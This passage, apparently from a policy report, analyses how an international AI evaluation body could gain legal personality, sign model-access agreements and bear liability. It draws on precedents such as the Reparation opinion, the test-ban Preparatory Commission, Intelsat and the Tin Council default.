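The comparison with FINRA gives the September plan limited support, because FINRA's power over brokers comes from US law. FINRA is a private corporation, but the law makes most brokerage firms join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules. Without similar laws, a developer that disliked the new Authority's findings could leave.

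### Whether others would trust it

Critics think a body funded by the companies will not judge them harshly. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept standards from an American industry-funded body. According to 李, some in the industry fear that the Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have little say in its standards.

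In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that voluntary industry commitments were not enough. They asked for an international body to oversee standards for containing dangerous models and keep a register of serious incidents (CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). Lehane (2026) had given OpenAI's answer a month earlier in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, saying that industry standards would complement mandatory rules and could start sooner. This is reasonable as long as the mandatory rules arrive, but without them there would be only the companies' own body.

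Nguyen and colleagues think that careful design could answer much of the objection. In their plan, only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, while companies would fund shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. Companies would commit money and model access for several years in the same agreement, so they could not quietly withdraw either. Allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats.

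Private law can accommodate all of this, and the Global Fund has worked with a mixed board for more than twenty years. Members of an association can usually amend its articles, so companies with enough votes could later remove the reserved seats unless the articles gave the other members a veto. A foundation's purpose is harder to change. But neither form would let the body force a developer to submit a model. Like a treaty body, it would need a government to make testing a condition of release, as Hassabis proposed for the United States.

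## Whether a body can be a legal person without a treaty in force

Governments can create an international evaluator by adopting a resolution together, without waiting for ratifications, as they would with a treaty, or putting the evaluator under one country's company law. But it may then be unclear whether the new body is a legal person. International law determines this for its dealings with states, and national law for its contracts with developers. Scholars have mostly debated legal personality under international law, although much of the practical difficulty, such as the Arab Monetary Fund's in London, arose under national law.

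### Founders' intentions or facts

According to the *will theory*, a body has international legal personality because its founders intended it to. They may state this in its constituent instrument, as the states that founded the International Seabed Authority did, or a court may infer it from the powers they gave the body. According to the *factual theory*, which lawyers usually call the objective theory, a body has personality if its organs can take decisions separately from its members and it has functions to carry out among states, whatever its founders wrote. The Norwegian lawyer Finn Seyersted was the best-known defender of this view from the 1960s.

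The choice of theory makes no difference for most bodies. The Network of AI testing institutes isn't an international person under either theory, because its members have neither declared it one nor given it its own organs.

The OSCE is a harder case. On the factual theory, it has probably been a legal person since the 1990s, because it has a secretariat, a budget and decision-making councils. On the will theory it isn't one, because its participating states have never agreed to make it one. The governments' behaviour supports the will theory, since they would hardly have spent years on a convention if they thought the OSCE already had legal personality. A defender of the factual theory can reply that the governments also wanted immunities and certainty, and that governments can be mistaken about the law.

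The will theory also raises a question of fairness. It lets governments open a joint office without discovering later that they have created a new legal person with claims against them. But a developer dealing with an evaluator run by ten governments can see only its director, staff and building, not what the governments intended. The developer would have reason to complain if they ran the evaluator for years and then denied that it existed in law.

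### What the International Court of Justice decided in 1949

In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN wanted to claim compensation from the state responsible, but the Charter did not expressly provide for such claims, and Israel, which controlled that part of the city, had not yet joined. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring a claim. The Court's opinion, *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), reasoned roughly as follows:

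1. The text of the Charter doesn't settle whether the UN has international personality, so the Court had to ask what kind of organisation the founders meant to create.
2. The Charter gives the UN organs and special tasks. It requires members to assist the UN and to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and it gives the UN legal capacity in each member's territory.
3. Practice pointed the same way. The UN had already become a party to treaties, and the 1946 convention on its immunities created rights and duties between the UN and each signatory. The Court found it hard to see how such a convention could work unless both sides were international persons.
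4. The UN could not do what its founders intended without personality. By giving it those tasks, the members had also given it the legal means to perform them.
5. This did not make the UN a state. Its rights and duties depend on its purposes and functions. They include bringing international claims, because the UN couldn't work effectively if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together each time.

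In its 1949 Reparation for Injuries opinion, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses when one of its agents was injured. It also held, by eleven votes to four, that the UN could claim for the harm to the agent. The majority inferred this power because people on dangerous missions for the UN should not have to depend on their own governments for protection. The same reasoning could give an AI evaluator a power that its founding resolution omits, if the evaluator could not do its work without that power.

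Supporters of both theories cite the opinion. The Court found that the UN "was intended to exercise and enjoy, and is in fact exercising and enjoying" rights that only personality could explain. That finding rests on both intention and fact, but in the surrounding reasoning the Court repeatedly refers to what the founders wanted. It seems to have used the facts mainly as evidence of the founders' intentions, which fits the will theory somewhat better.

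### Whether a small body's personality binds outsiders

The UN's claim also had to be valid against a state that wasn't a member. The Court held that fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community", had the power to create an entity with "objective international personality". A non-member therefore could not defeat a claim by denying that the UN was a legal person.

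This sentence is hard to apply to a small body. WAICO's 38 signatories are about a fifth of the UN's membership, and the Network has only ten members. If the Court relied on the share of the world's states that took part, a small body's legal personality binds only its members and the states that choose to recognise it.

The International Law Commission, whose members the UN General Assembly elects to codify international law, reads the Court more generously. In its *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011), it observes that the Court appeared to favour the view that an organisation's personality, where it exists, is objective. It relies partly on later opinions in which the Court referred to international organisations in general terms. This reading makes good sense for the Commission's subject, the responsibility of organisations for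 wrongful acts. If an evaluator's staff broke an obligation to a non-member state, it would be perverse to excuse the evaluator because the injured state had never recognised it. The argument is weaker when a small body wants to bring a claim, because a handful of governments would then be imposing a new claimant on all other states.

Governments rarely have to decide whether a small organisation is a legal person, because a non-member that makes an agreement with one has in practice accepted it as such. An evaluator with ten members should therefore get such an agreement before it sends anyone to a non-member's territory. It would need one anyway for immunity, which the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion does not give it.

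### The words "or other instrument"

Under the 2011 articles, a body counts as an international organisation only if it has a legal personality of its own in international law and its founders set it up by treaty "or other instrument governed by international law". According to the Commission's commentary, the other instruments include resolutions adopted by an international organisation or a conference of states. The commentary cites the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and the Pan American Institute of Geography and History as bodies founded this way. The Nordic Council also began without a treaty, although its members concluded one later.

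The definition still excludes many bodies. The 2024 statement behind the Network of AI institutes only records intentions, so it is probably not an instrument governed by international law. The definition also excludes private-law bodies, even if states join them. The Commission mentions the World Conservation Union, which has more than 70 states among its members, and the Institut du Monde Arabe, which 20 states established as a French foundation. An evaluator incorporated as a Swiss association would also be excluded, unless its members later adopted an international instrument for it.

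The definition requires a body to have legal personality as well as a suitable founding document. On how a body acquires personality, the Commission reports one view that a single obligation under international law is enough and another that more is necessary, without choosing between them. It adds that the International Court of Justice does not seem to have set strict conditions. The familiar clause on contracts, property and lawsuits is not a condition for international personality. According to the Commission, that clause is meant to oblige member states to recognise the body in their own law.

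According to the commentary, states can take part in an organisation through their agencies, as they do in the Arab States Broadcasting Union, whose full members are broadcasters. National testing institutes could therefore be the members of an AI evaluator. An organisation also doesn't need several states. Sierra Leone and the United Nations set up the Special Court for Sierra Leone by agreement, and a host state could create an evaluator with the UN in the same way.

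The definition's weight is less certain. The Commission wrote it only for the law of responsibility. It also warns that many of its articles rest on limited practice and that their authority will depend on how states and organisations receive them. *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations* records that the General Assembly merely took note of the articles in December 2011 and annexed them to a resolution. The articles are good evidence that founders can use a resolution to establish a body, but no national court has to follow them.

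### The nuclear test-ban commission

The best evidence from practice is the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which has worked for thirty years although the treaty is not in force. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and enters into force only after 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, have ratified it. Among them, the United States and China have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

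The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system has to be ready on the day the treaty takes effect, so the signatories met in New York on 19 November 1996 and created a Preparatory Commission to build it beforehand. Paragraph 7 of the CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) gives the Commission "standing as an international organization", authority to enter into agreements, and any other legal capacity it needs for its functions. The Commission lasts until the end of the first conference of the treaty's parties, when its rights, assets and obligations pass to the permanent organisation.

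The Commission has used these powers extensively. It first met the day after the resolution, concluded a host agreement with Austria, and opened its secretariat in Vienna on 17 March 1997. It is not part of the UN, but it signed a relationship agreement with the UN in June 2000. It also makes agreements with countries that host its monitoring stations and with tsunami warning centres that use its data, according to the CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*. Other governments and organisations have treated the Commission as a legal person throughout. The UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Preparatory Commission*, for instance, says it has the status of an international organisation.

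The Commission satisfies both theories, because its founders stated their intention and it has organs, staff and equipment. It shows that a body can be a legal person before its own treaty enters into force. A sceptic can object that the resolution is a treaty under another name, because signatories have to pay annual contributions on a scale based on the UN's, and the resolution suspends the vote of any that is more than a year late, unless the Commission excuses it. But even if the resolution is such an agreement, it bound governments without a further round of ratification, so it is just as useful to founders who need to act quickly.

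States that sign a future AI treaty could adopt a similar resolution on the same day, and the evaluator could start work while parliaments considered the treaty. The resolution would have to provide broader immunities than the 1996 one, because paragraph 22 requires only the host country to give the Commission and its staff the legal status and immunities they need. Agreements with the countries that have stations can provide much of the missing protection for a network of seismometers and other sensors, but an AI evaluator would also need protection in any country where it stored a company's model.

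### Two climate boards that got their capacity from a host

The parties to a climate treaty have twice created a fund and then asked one country to give the fund's board legal capacity. In both cases the climate treaty was in force, but the board had no treaty of its own.

The Adaptation Fund pays for projects that help developing countries cope with climate change. In 2008, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol decided that its board should have legal capacity, mainly so that it could give money directly to institutions in those countries. This "direct access" requires a contract with each recipient. In November 2009, the board accepted Germany's offer to give it legal capacity, but its secretariat stayed in Washington and the World Bank remained trustee of the money (IISD 2009). Germany passed the law granting that capacity on 1 February 2011, more than two years after the parties' decision.

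The Bundestag's *Act to establish the legal capacity of the Adaptation Fund Board* (2011) gives the board the usual three powers "in the Federal Republic of Germany" and names the chair and vice-chair as the people who act for it. The English translation limits the third power to instituting legal proceedings, but the German wording, *vor Gericht zu stehen*, means to appear in court, which would naturally include being sued. For immunities, the Act applies parts of two agreements between Germany and the UN. As a result, the head of the UN climate secretariat, not the board, decides whether to waive the immunity of the board's property.

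The Adaptation Fund (2011) announced that it had become "an independent international legal entity". The German Act does not support so broad a description, because it confers legal capacity only in Germany. Germany can't decide whom courts in other countries, such as France or India, will treat as a legal person.

The loss and damage fund, which helps poor countries recover from climate disasters, followed the same route faster. According to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Board to COP 29 and CMA 6*, the 2023 climate conference decided that the fund's board "will be conferred with" the personality and capacity it needed. The phrase does not specify who would confer them. The board chose the Philippines as its host in July 2024. The Philippine Senate passed a bill on 19 August, the House of Representatives adopted it two days later, and the president signed it on 28 August.

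The Congress of the Philippines' *The Loss and Damage Fund Board Act* (2024) gives the board "juridical personality with full legal capacity". It also empowers the board to negotiate and conclude an arrangement with the World Bank as the fund's interim trustee and host of its secretariat, a power that is not on the standard list. In Devex's *New climate fund makes progress on a leader but not on scale*, the campaigner Harjeet Singh explains that this would keep control with the board if it ever had to dismiss the World Bank and find another trustee. An AI evaluator that borrowed a secretariat from a larger organisation might want the same independence. The Act leaves immunities to other agreements, and the UNFCCC records that the board and the Philippines have since concluded a host country agreement.

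These cases don't help much in choosing between the theories. The will theory can explain both boards because the conferences announced that they wanted the boards to have personality, and the factual theory can explain them because each board takes decisions and controls money. The cases do show that nearly 200 governments, acting together, found a country whose legislature would give a board the power to make contracts, rather than relying on their own decision to do so.

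A host country can also give a body legal capacity by agreement. The secretariat of ACCOBAMS, a treaty that protects whales and dolphins in the Mediterranean and Black Seas, had worked in Monaco for years when the parties decided to clarify its legal personality. The text attached to ACCOBAMS's *Approval of the Headquarters Agreement with the Host Country* (2010) commits Monaco to "recognize the legal personality" of the secretariat and its capacity to contract, own property and be a party to lawsuits. This is slightly circular, because the secretariat needed some legal personality to make the agreement with Monaco. The parties may have noticed this, since their resolution authorised the chair and the executive secretary to sign on behalf of the parties, although the agreement names the secretariat as Monaco's counterpart.

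### Capacity in 27 countries at once

The European Union can give a body legal capacity in all its member states without asking each legislature. Under an EU decision of December 2022 on digital policy, at least three member states can apply to the European Commission to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) for a joint project. The consortium becomes a legal person when the Commission's decision takes effect. It then has the widest legal capacity that each member state's law gives to legal entities, so it can own property, make contracts and go to court in every member state.

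The European Commission set up the Alliance for Language Technologies in February 2024 to gather data in European languages and support the development of language models. The Alliance has its seat in Villers-Cotterêts, France. It can contract with a software company in Poland or Spain without needing a law in either country that names it.

An EDIC is a strong example of quick incorporation, but it does little to show that a body can have legal personality without a treaty. The Commission's decision gives an EDIC personality only because the EU's own treaties are in force and make EU law binding on the members. Governments outside the EU could not copy the method for a worldwide evaluator unless they already belonged to an organisation with similar powers. European states could use an EDIC as their own testing body, which would then join a wider network. A court in California or Singapore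 would probably treat the EDIC much like any other body formed under foreign law.

### English courts look for a national law

The theories of international personality have had little influence on English judges, who look for a national law that makes the body a legal person. For an organisation that Britain has joined, that law is usually an order like the Tin Council's, now made under the International Organisations Act 1968. For example, the international fund that compensates victims of oil spills is a corporation in English law because of the Act and a 1979 order, as the New Law Journal's *Oil pollution* (2014) explains.

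For an organisation that Britain has not joined, the leading case is *Arab Monetary Fund v. Hashim and Others (No 3)* (1991). The House of Lords relied on the Emirati decree out of comity, the respect that courts give to the laws of other countries, and treated the Fund much like a foreign company. Because the Fund could sue, the English courts were later able to order Jawad Hashim, its former director-general, to pay about $50 million plus $83.5 million in interest. Hashim had signed the Fund's 1977 agreement on immunities with the Emirates, but he and some of his co-defendants later denied that the Fund had the capacity to sue.

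This approach should work for a body founded by resolution, because it depends on the foreign law that gives the body personality. But the wording of that law might matter. The Philippine statute makes the loss and damage board a juridical person without any territorial limit, which is close to what the Emirates did for the Fund. The German Act, by contrast, gives the Adaptation Fund Board certain powers in Germany. A defendant in London could argue that Germany had only let a foreign committee do business there, without creating a corporate body for other countries to recognise. The board would have a good argument that a committee with the power to own property and appear in court is in substance a legal person. An AI evaluator's founders could avoid this dispute by asking the host to copy the Philippine wording.

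A host state could take over a body that depends on its law by changing that law. An English court considered a similar problem in *Westland Helicopters Ltd v. Arab Organization for Industrialization* (1994). Egypt and several Gulf states had created an arms manufacturer by treaty. The Gulf states later declared it liquidated, and Egypt tried to continue it under Egyptian law. The judge held that international law governed the organisation's constitution and who could act for it, so Egypt could not remake it alone. Founders can strengthen this protection by stating in the resolution that no member's law governs the body's internal affairs.

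### American courts and the 1945 Act

In the United States, a general statute, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, lets qualifying organisations make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits. To qualify, a body must be a public international organisation in which the United States participates, and the President must designate it by executive order. US participation must be under a treaty or an act of Congress that authorises or funds it. Designation also gives the organisation immunities, which the Supreme Court narrowed in *Jam v. IFC* and which the President can limit or withdraw.

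The Act does not require a ratified treaty. An AI evaluator that governments founded by resolution could qualify if Congress funded a contribution to it and the President then designated it. For the OSCE, which does not consider itself an international person, Congress passed a separate provision, and an executive order of December 1996 put the 1993 decision on capacity and immunities into effect in American law. The harder condition for an AI evaluator to meet is US participation. If the United States stayed out, as it has with WAICO, the evaluator could not use the Act unless Congress made an exception.

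The Arab Monetary Fund was in that position when the Hashims moved to Arizona and filed for bankruptcy. Their lawyers repeatedly told the court that one main purpose was to escape the English judgment. The Hashims argued that the Fund couldn't take part in the case because the United States had not joined it and no President had designated it. The Fund answered, among other things, that it was an instrumentality of a foreign state. The United States Bankruptcy Court for Arizona rejected that argument in *In Re Hashim* because no single state owned a majority of the Fund. The court added that letting states combine their shares to meet that test would make parts of the 1945 Act rather pointless.

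That left the question whether American courts should, as a matter of comity, respect the English decision on the Fund's capacity, and with it the law of the Emirates. *In re Hashim and Others* (1997), a law report of the case, lists this among the issues. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled in the Fund's favour on enforcing the English award of legal costs in America. An undesignated organisation can therefore succeed in an American court. But the Fund already had a judgment from a respected foreign court, which an evaluator trying to enforce its first contract would not have.

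### What a body founded by resolution could do

Suppose ten governments adopt a resolution creating an AI evaluator, give it a director and a council, and copy paragraph 7 of the test-ban resolution. The table shows what the evaluator could probably do in each group of countries.

| Where | Agreements with the government | Contracts with a developer | Immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding states | Yes, because they have accepted its personality | Only where national law recognises the evaluator | Only where the state has granted it |
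| Host state | Yes, starting with a headquarters agreement | Yes, once a statute or an agreement with legal effect gives it capacity | As far as the statute or agreement provides |
| Other states | Yes, if the government is willing | Probably, if courts recognise a legal person created by the host's law | None without a further grant |

A founding state's courts may not accept the evaluator just because its government voted for the resolution, though the government may assume they will. In Britain, at least, the evaluator would still need an order, an act or the host state's law to rely on. Getting legal capacity under the host state's law is therefore the most urgent step. A willing legislature can grant it within weeks, as in the Philippines, though Germany took more than a year after the Adaptation Fund Board had accepted its offer.

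Until the host's law is in force, the evaluator shouldn't sign an access agreement in its own name. One of the founding institutes could sign instead, with the developer consenting in advance to a later transfer of the agreement to the evaluator. The developer would then know from the first day who the other party is, without having to predict which theory of legal personality a judge might apply.

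## Who signs contracts and who pays if they fail

Once a developer knows which legal person will sign its access agreement as the evaluator, it has to check the contract's wording to see what the evaluator is promising. It also has to find out whether the evaluator could pay for breaking that promise, which depends on the evaluator's own money and on whether its members have agreed to cover its debts.

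### The terms of an access agreement

| Term | What the parties have to settle | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of testing | Which versions of the model, for how long, with or without a copy of the weights, and with safeguards on or off | The developer may change the model during the test |
| Confidentiality | Who may see the model, the test questions and the results, and when the evaluator must delete its copies | Member governments may expect to see everything |
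| Publication | What the evaluator may publish and how long the developer has to comment first | A developer's veto would make the evaluator look dependent |
| Liability | Who pays for a leak or for damage to outsiders, and up to what limit | The loss could exceed the evaluator's whole budget |
| Governing law | Which country's law, or which international rules, a judge or arbitrator would apply | Governments dislike submitting to each other's law |
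| Dispute clause | Which court or arbitrators would decide | An evaluator may have immunity from lawsuits |

A treaty organisation or a private-law body could agree to all six terms in its own name. A hosted body could negotiate them, but its host would have to sign and might insist on its own standard conditions.

Each member of an informal network would have to sign its own contracts. The members could agree on a common template, but they would struggle to make the clauses on liability and governing law identical. A US federal agency, for instance, generally can't promise to cover an unlimited loss, because federal law forbids it to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. A university institute like Singapore's might be allowed to make that promise but lack the money to cover the loss.

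### What the British and American institutes have signed

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is one of the few testing arrangements with a public text. Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, signed it with Demis Hassabis in December 2025. The parties are the Secretary of State, acting for the Crown, and Google LLC in California. The AI Security Institute, which does the testing, is part of Kendall's department and is not a party. For 36 months, Google DeepMind is to give the institute "priority technical access" to its most advanced models and exchange technical information with it. Most of the document covers other subjects, such as AI tools for schools and laboratories.

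The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding" and creates no financial commitments. Of the six terms, it covers only two, both partially. It outlines the scope of the work, and on confidentiality it bars the two sides from processing personal data between them without a separate agreement. It has no clause on trade secrets, publication, liability, governing law or disputes. These omissions aren't necessarily an oversight, because the memorandum allows for binding agreements alongside it, and the detailed terms for testing a particular model would belong in those. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* similarly describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations".

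Less is public about the American agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. They let the US centre test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards, staff from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all five leading American developers were taking part. NIST's announcement doesn't specify whether a court could enforce the agreements, or give any terms on publication, liability or disputes.

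The American centre has also been an unstable partner. In May 2026 it had no permanent basis in statute. By November it had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A contract with NIST or the Commerce Department would survive a change of name, but the results of a developer that thought it was dealing with a technical agency could go to people it had not expected. A company in a dispute with part of the government, as Anthropic has been with the Pentagon since early 2026, would want the confidentiality clause to name the agencies that may see its model.

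Companies grant all this access at their own discretion. Nguyen and colleagues describe the usual practice as access under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. Unless a developer has agreed to provide access for several releases, it can withhold its next model without breaching any agreement. Seabed miners and internet registries, by contrast, sign their contracts because they need something the other side controls.

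Governments have so far put more pressure on companies without changing the legal position. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). That month Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). On 30 September six companies joined a "morally binding" White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

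The same companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Unless the White House sets minimum terms, each company will negotiate the scope of the audit and the right to publish with an auditor it is paying.

### How the IAEA bought ninety tonnes of uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has shown that a technical body can sign large contracts for dangerous material. It owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states that can't buy any elsewhere. Low-enriched uranium is the basic ingredient of fuel for most nuclear power stations. To set up the reserve, the IAEA had to use its international personality to make agreements with governments and its legal capacity to sign contracts with companies.

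The agreements with governments came first. According to the IAEA, its board authorised the reserve on 3 December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it in July 2011. Negotiating the host agreement took almost four years. The board approved it on 11 June 2015, together with an agreement that let the uranium cross Russia. The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed the host agreement on 27 August. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan, IAEA Sign Milestone Agreements for Kazakhstan to Host LEU Bank* (2015) reports that the IAEA signed a second agreement that day, with Kazakhstan's energy ministry, on physically establishing the reserve. The IAEA also concluded a transit agreement with China, which gave it a second route.

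The storage building opened in August 2017. After an open tender, the IAEA signed supply contracts with Orano of France and Kazatomprom of Kazakhstan in November 2018 (International Panel on Fissile Materials 2018). The purchase was the agency's largest since its founding in 1957. The agency also needed transport contracts, including ones with KTZ Express of Kazakhstan and Tenex of Russia (NucNet).

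Orano delivered 32 cylinders of uranium to the IAEA in October 2019, and Kazatomprom delivered another 28 that December. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* puts the total at 90 tonnes, typically enough to fill the core of one large reactor. The IAEA owns the uranium, but the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which runs the store, has the main responsibility for its safety and security. An AI evaluator that rented space in a commercial data centre would need to divide responsibility in a similar way, and its access agreement would have to state whether the evaluator or the data centre's operator would pay the developer after a leak.

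The suppliers also had a buyer with money, since donors including the United States, the European Union, Kuwait and the Nuclear Threat Initiative had pledged $150 million to set up the reserve and run it until 2036. The purchase is weaker evidence that companies would trust an evaluator with secrets, because Orano and Kazatomprom are in the business of selling uranium and only had to deliver it and be paid. The whole arrangement is also untested, since no state had asked for any of the uranium when the plant's operator commented on it in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*.

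### Intelsat before it was a legal person

A group of governments can also buy expensive technology together without creating a legal person, if one member signs for the rest. Intelsat, which built the first worldwide system of communications satellites, worked like this from 1964 to 1973.

Two agreements, both opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964, set up the global commercial satellite system. Governments signed the main one, and either governments or the telephone bodies they chose signed the Special Agreement, which contained the commercial terms. The signatory for the United States was the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a company Congress had authorised two years earlier. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) made Comsat the manager of the whole system. Comsat chose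 the contractors and signed every contract in its own name, unless a committee of the signatories directed otherwise. The signatories owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to their contributions.

The committee was meant to limit Comsat's control. It had to approve any contract above $500,000, and each signatory's vote was proportional to its share of the costs. Comsat began with 61%, Britain with 8.4%, and France and West Germany with 6.1% each. On large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest signatory's vote by at least 12.5 points, so approval initially required 73.5% of the vote and Comsat couldn't approve one alone. If the committee had still not approved a contract needed for the first satellites after sixty days, the margin fell to 8.5 points. The others could never outvote Comsat, because the agreement reserved at most 17% for later members, which would have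 left Comsat with just over half the vote.

Intelsat's members argued about this arrangement at a conference in Washington in 1969, and the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Committee II* (1969) sets out both sides. The United States wanted to keep it. The American delegation pointed out that nearly every legal system lets an agent sign for others, and that Comsat had already done so for a new series of satellites and for tracking stations in Italy and Australia. The signatories were liable for the debts and would share them in proportion to their quotas. If Intelsat became a separate legal person, it would be doubtful whether suppliers could still claim against the members, so suppliers might hesitate to deal with it unless it held substantial cash. The Americans also had a reason of their own to object to separate legal personality, because Comsat might lose tax deductions for its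 share of the expenses.

Switzerland replied that the other signatories had no direct rights under contracts that Comsat signed. They could act against a supplier only through Comsat, which left governments dependent on a private company under American law. Suing the members was also harder than the Americans suggested. Most governments could be sued at home but had immunity abroad, so no single court could hear a case against all of them. The Swiss thought this alone should make suppliers prefer to contract with a separate legal person.

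The permanent agreement gave Intelsat legal personality, as most members of the interim committee had recommended. The agreement dates from August 1971 and took effect on 12 February 1973, after two-thirds of the member states, with at least two-thirds of the shares, had joined. Its text is in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). Comsat continued to do much of the technical work, but under a contract with Intelsat.

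| | 1964 to 1973 | After February 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed contracts | Comsat, for all the signatories | Intelsat |
| Who owned the satellites | The signatories jointly | Intelsat, in which each signatory had a financial interest |
| Who went to court | Comsat as agent, or the signatories themselves | Intelsat |
| Who owed the debts | The signatories | Intelsat, with the members' own liability in doubt |

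The Network of AI testing institutes could copy the earlier arrangement. Its members could make a binding agreement that authorises the British institute to negotiate access agreements for all of them, with a committee to approve the important ones. They should not copy the 1964 clause on technical data. It normally required contractors to disclose inventions and data from their work to the committee, and it let every signatory use them in the system without paying royalties. An AI developer would want no member to see anything without the developer's consent.

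### The Tin Council's default

The American warning about suppliers in 1969 fits what happened to the International Tin Council in 1985. The Council, whose members were 23 states and the European Economic Community, traded on the London Metal Exchange. When the price of tin fell to a fixed floor or below, the Council's manager had to offer to buy tin until the price recovered or the money ran out, unless the Council instructed otherwise. The members had agreed to pay for a stock of 30,000 tonnes. The Council was to borrow to buy another 20,000 tonnes, with the tin as security and, if necessary, government guarantees.

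On 24 October 1985 the Council announced that it could not meet its obligations. A British trade minister put its gross commitments at more than £800 million, according to Hansard (1986), the record of Parliament. Mallory's *Conduct Unbecoming* puts its liabilities at £900 million, or $1.4 billion. The liabilities included bank loans and unfinished purchases from metal brokers. One member of Parliament said that 16 banks had 45,000 tonnes of tin to sell and that 13 brokers might lose up to £550 million.

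Britain offered to pay its share of the debts only if the other members paid theirs. Talks with the creditors collapsed in March 1986 when some tin-producing countries rejected the proposals, and the creditors went to court. Three groups of brokers already had arbitration awards against the Council, of about £16 million, £6 million and £5 million, but the Council did not pay them. The Council's headquarters agreement required an arbitration clause in formal contracts with British firms, but only one of the banks' loan contracts had one. The Council's immunity prevented the banks from suing it, so they sued its members.

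The case reached the House of Lords' *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd. v. Australia* (1989), which rejected every argument that the creditors made:

- **The Council was only a name under which its members traded.** The judges held that the capacities in Britain's 1972 order made no sense unless there was a separate legal person to use them.
- **The members were liable alongside the Council.** In English law only the parties to a contract are liable on it. Parliament could have made the members liable too, but the order did not do so.
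- **International law made members liable unless the treaty excluded it.** Lord Templeman saw no plausible evidence of such a rule. If it existed, an English court still could not enforce it, because Parliament had not made the treaty part of English law.
- **The Council had signed as its members' agent.** The order let the Council contract for itself, and the judges would not use the treaty to contradict the order.

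One firm of brokers also asked the court to appoint a receiver to collect whatever the members owed the Council. The request failed because any such debt arose from the treaty.

Lord Templeman also argued that if every member had been liable for all the Council's debts, each creditor would in practice have claimed the full sum from Britain, which would then have had to recover the other members' shares by diplomacy. Few governments would want to host an organisation on those terms. Lord Griffiths agreed with the result "with regret", because he thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". In 1944 a minister had assured Parliament that it was inconceivable for an international organisation to break a contract and leave the other party without redress. Lord Griffiths thought the governments should pay the Council's debts in proportion to their contributions, but that only diplomacy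 could achieve this.

Hansard (1990) records that by January 1990 the Council and all the known creditors of its tin operation had accepted a settlement of £182.5 million, payable on 30 March, with Britain contributing up to £31.79 million. The 36 creditors received slightly more than a third of what they had originally demanded, according to The Northern Miner's *Metal snips Bougainville on care and maintenance*. The settlement was about a fifth of Mallory's £900 million, probably because that gross figure took no account of the tin that creditors could sell. The creditors waited more than four years for this partial payment, even though the Council's members included some of the world's richest governments.

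### What a developer or its insurer should ask for

The International Tin Council's creditors gained little from its members' wealth because the members had not guaranteed its contracts. Lord Templeman said that anyone who deals with a company without guarantees or security does so at their own risk, and he applied the same rule to the Council. The International Law Commission's 2011 articles give outsiders slightly more protection. They make a member state responsible for an organisation's wrongful act if the state has accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led it to rely on that responsibility. But the articles cover only breaches of international law, and failing to pay a bill under an English contract normally isn't one.

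A developer should therefore ask member governments for a written guarantee that the developer can enforce directly. The guarantees under the tin treaty didn't give the banks this protection, because members gave them to the Council, up to a fixed amount. If governments won't guarantee the evaluator's debts, the evaluator could deposit money with a third party or buy liability insurance that covers the developer directly.

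An insurer that pays a developer for a leak usually takes over the developer's claim against whoever caused the loss. That claim is worth little if the evaluator responsible is immune from suit or has no money, so the insurer would charge more or refuse cover. It would also want a limit on liability, since the theft of a leading model's weights is hard to price.

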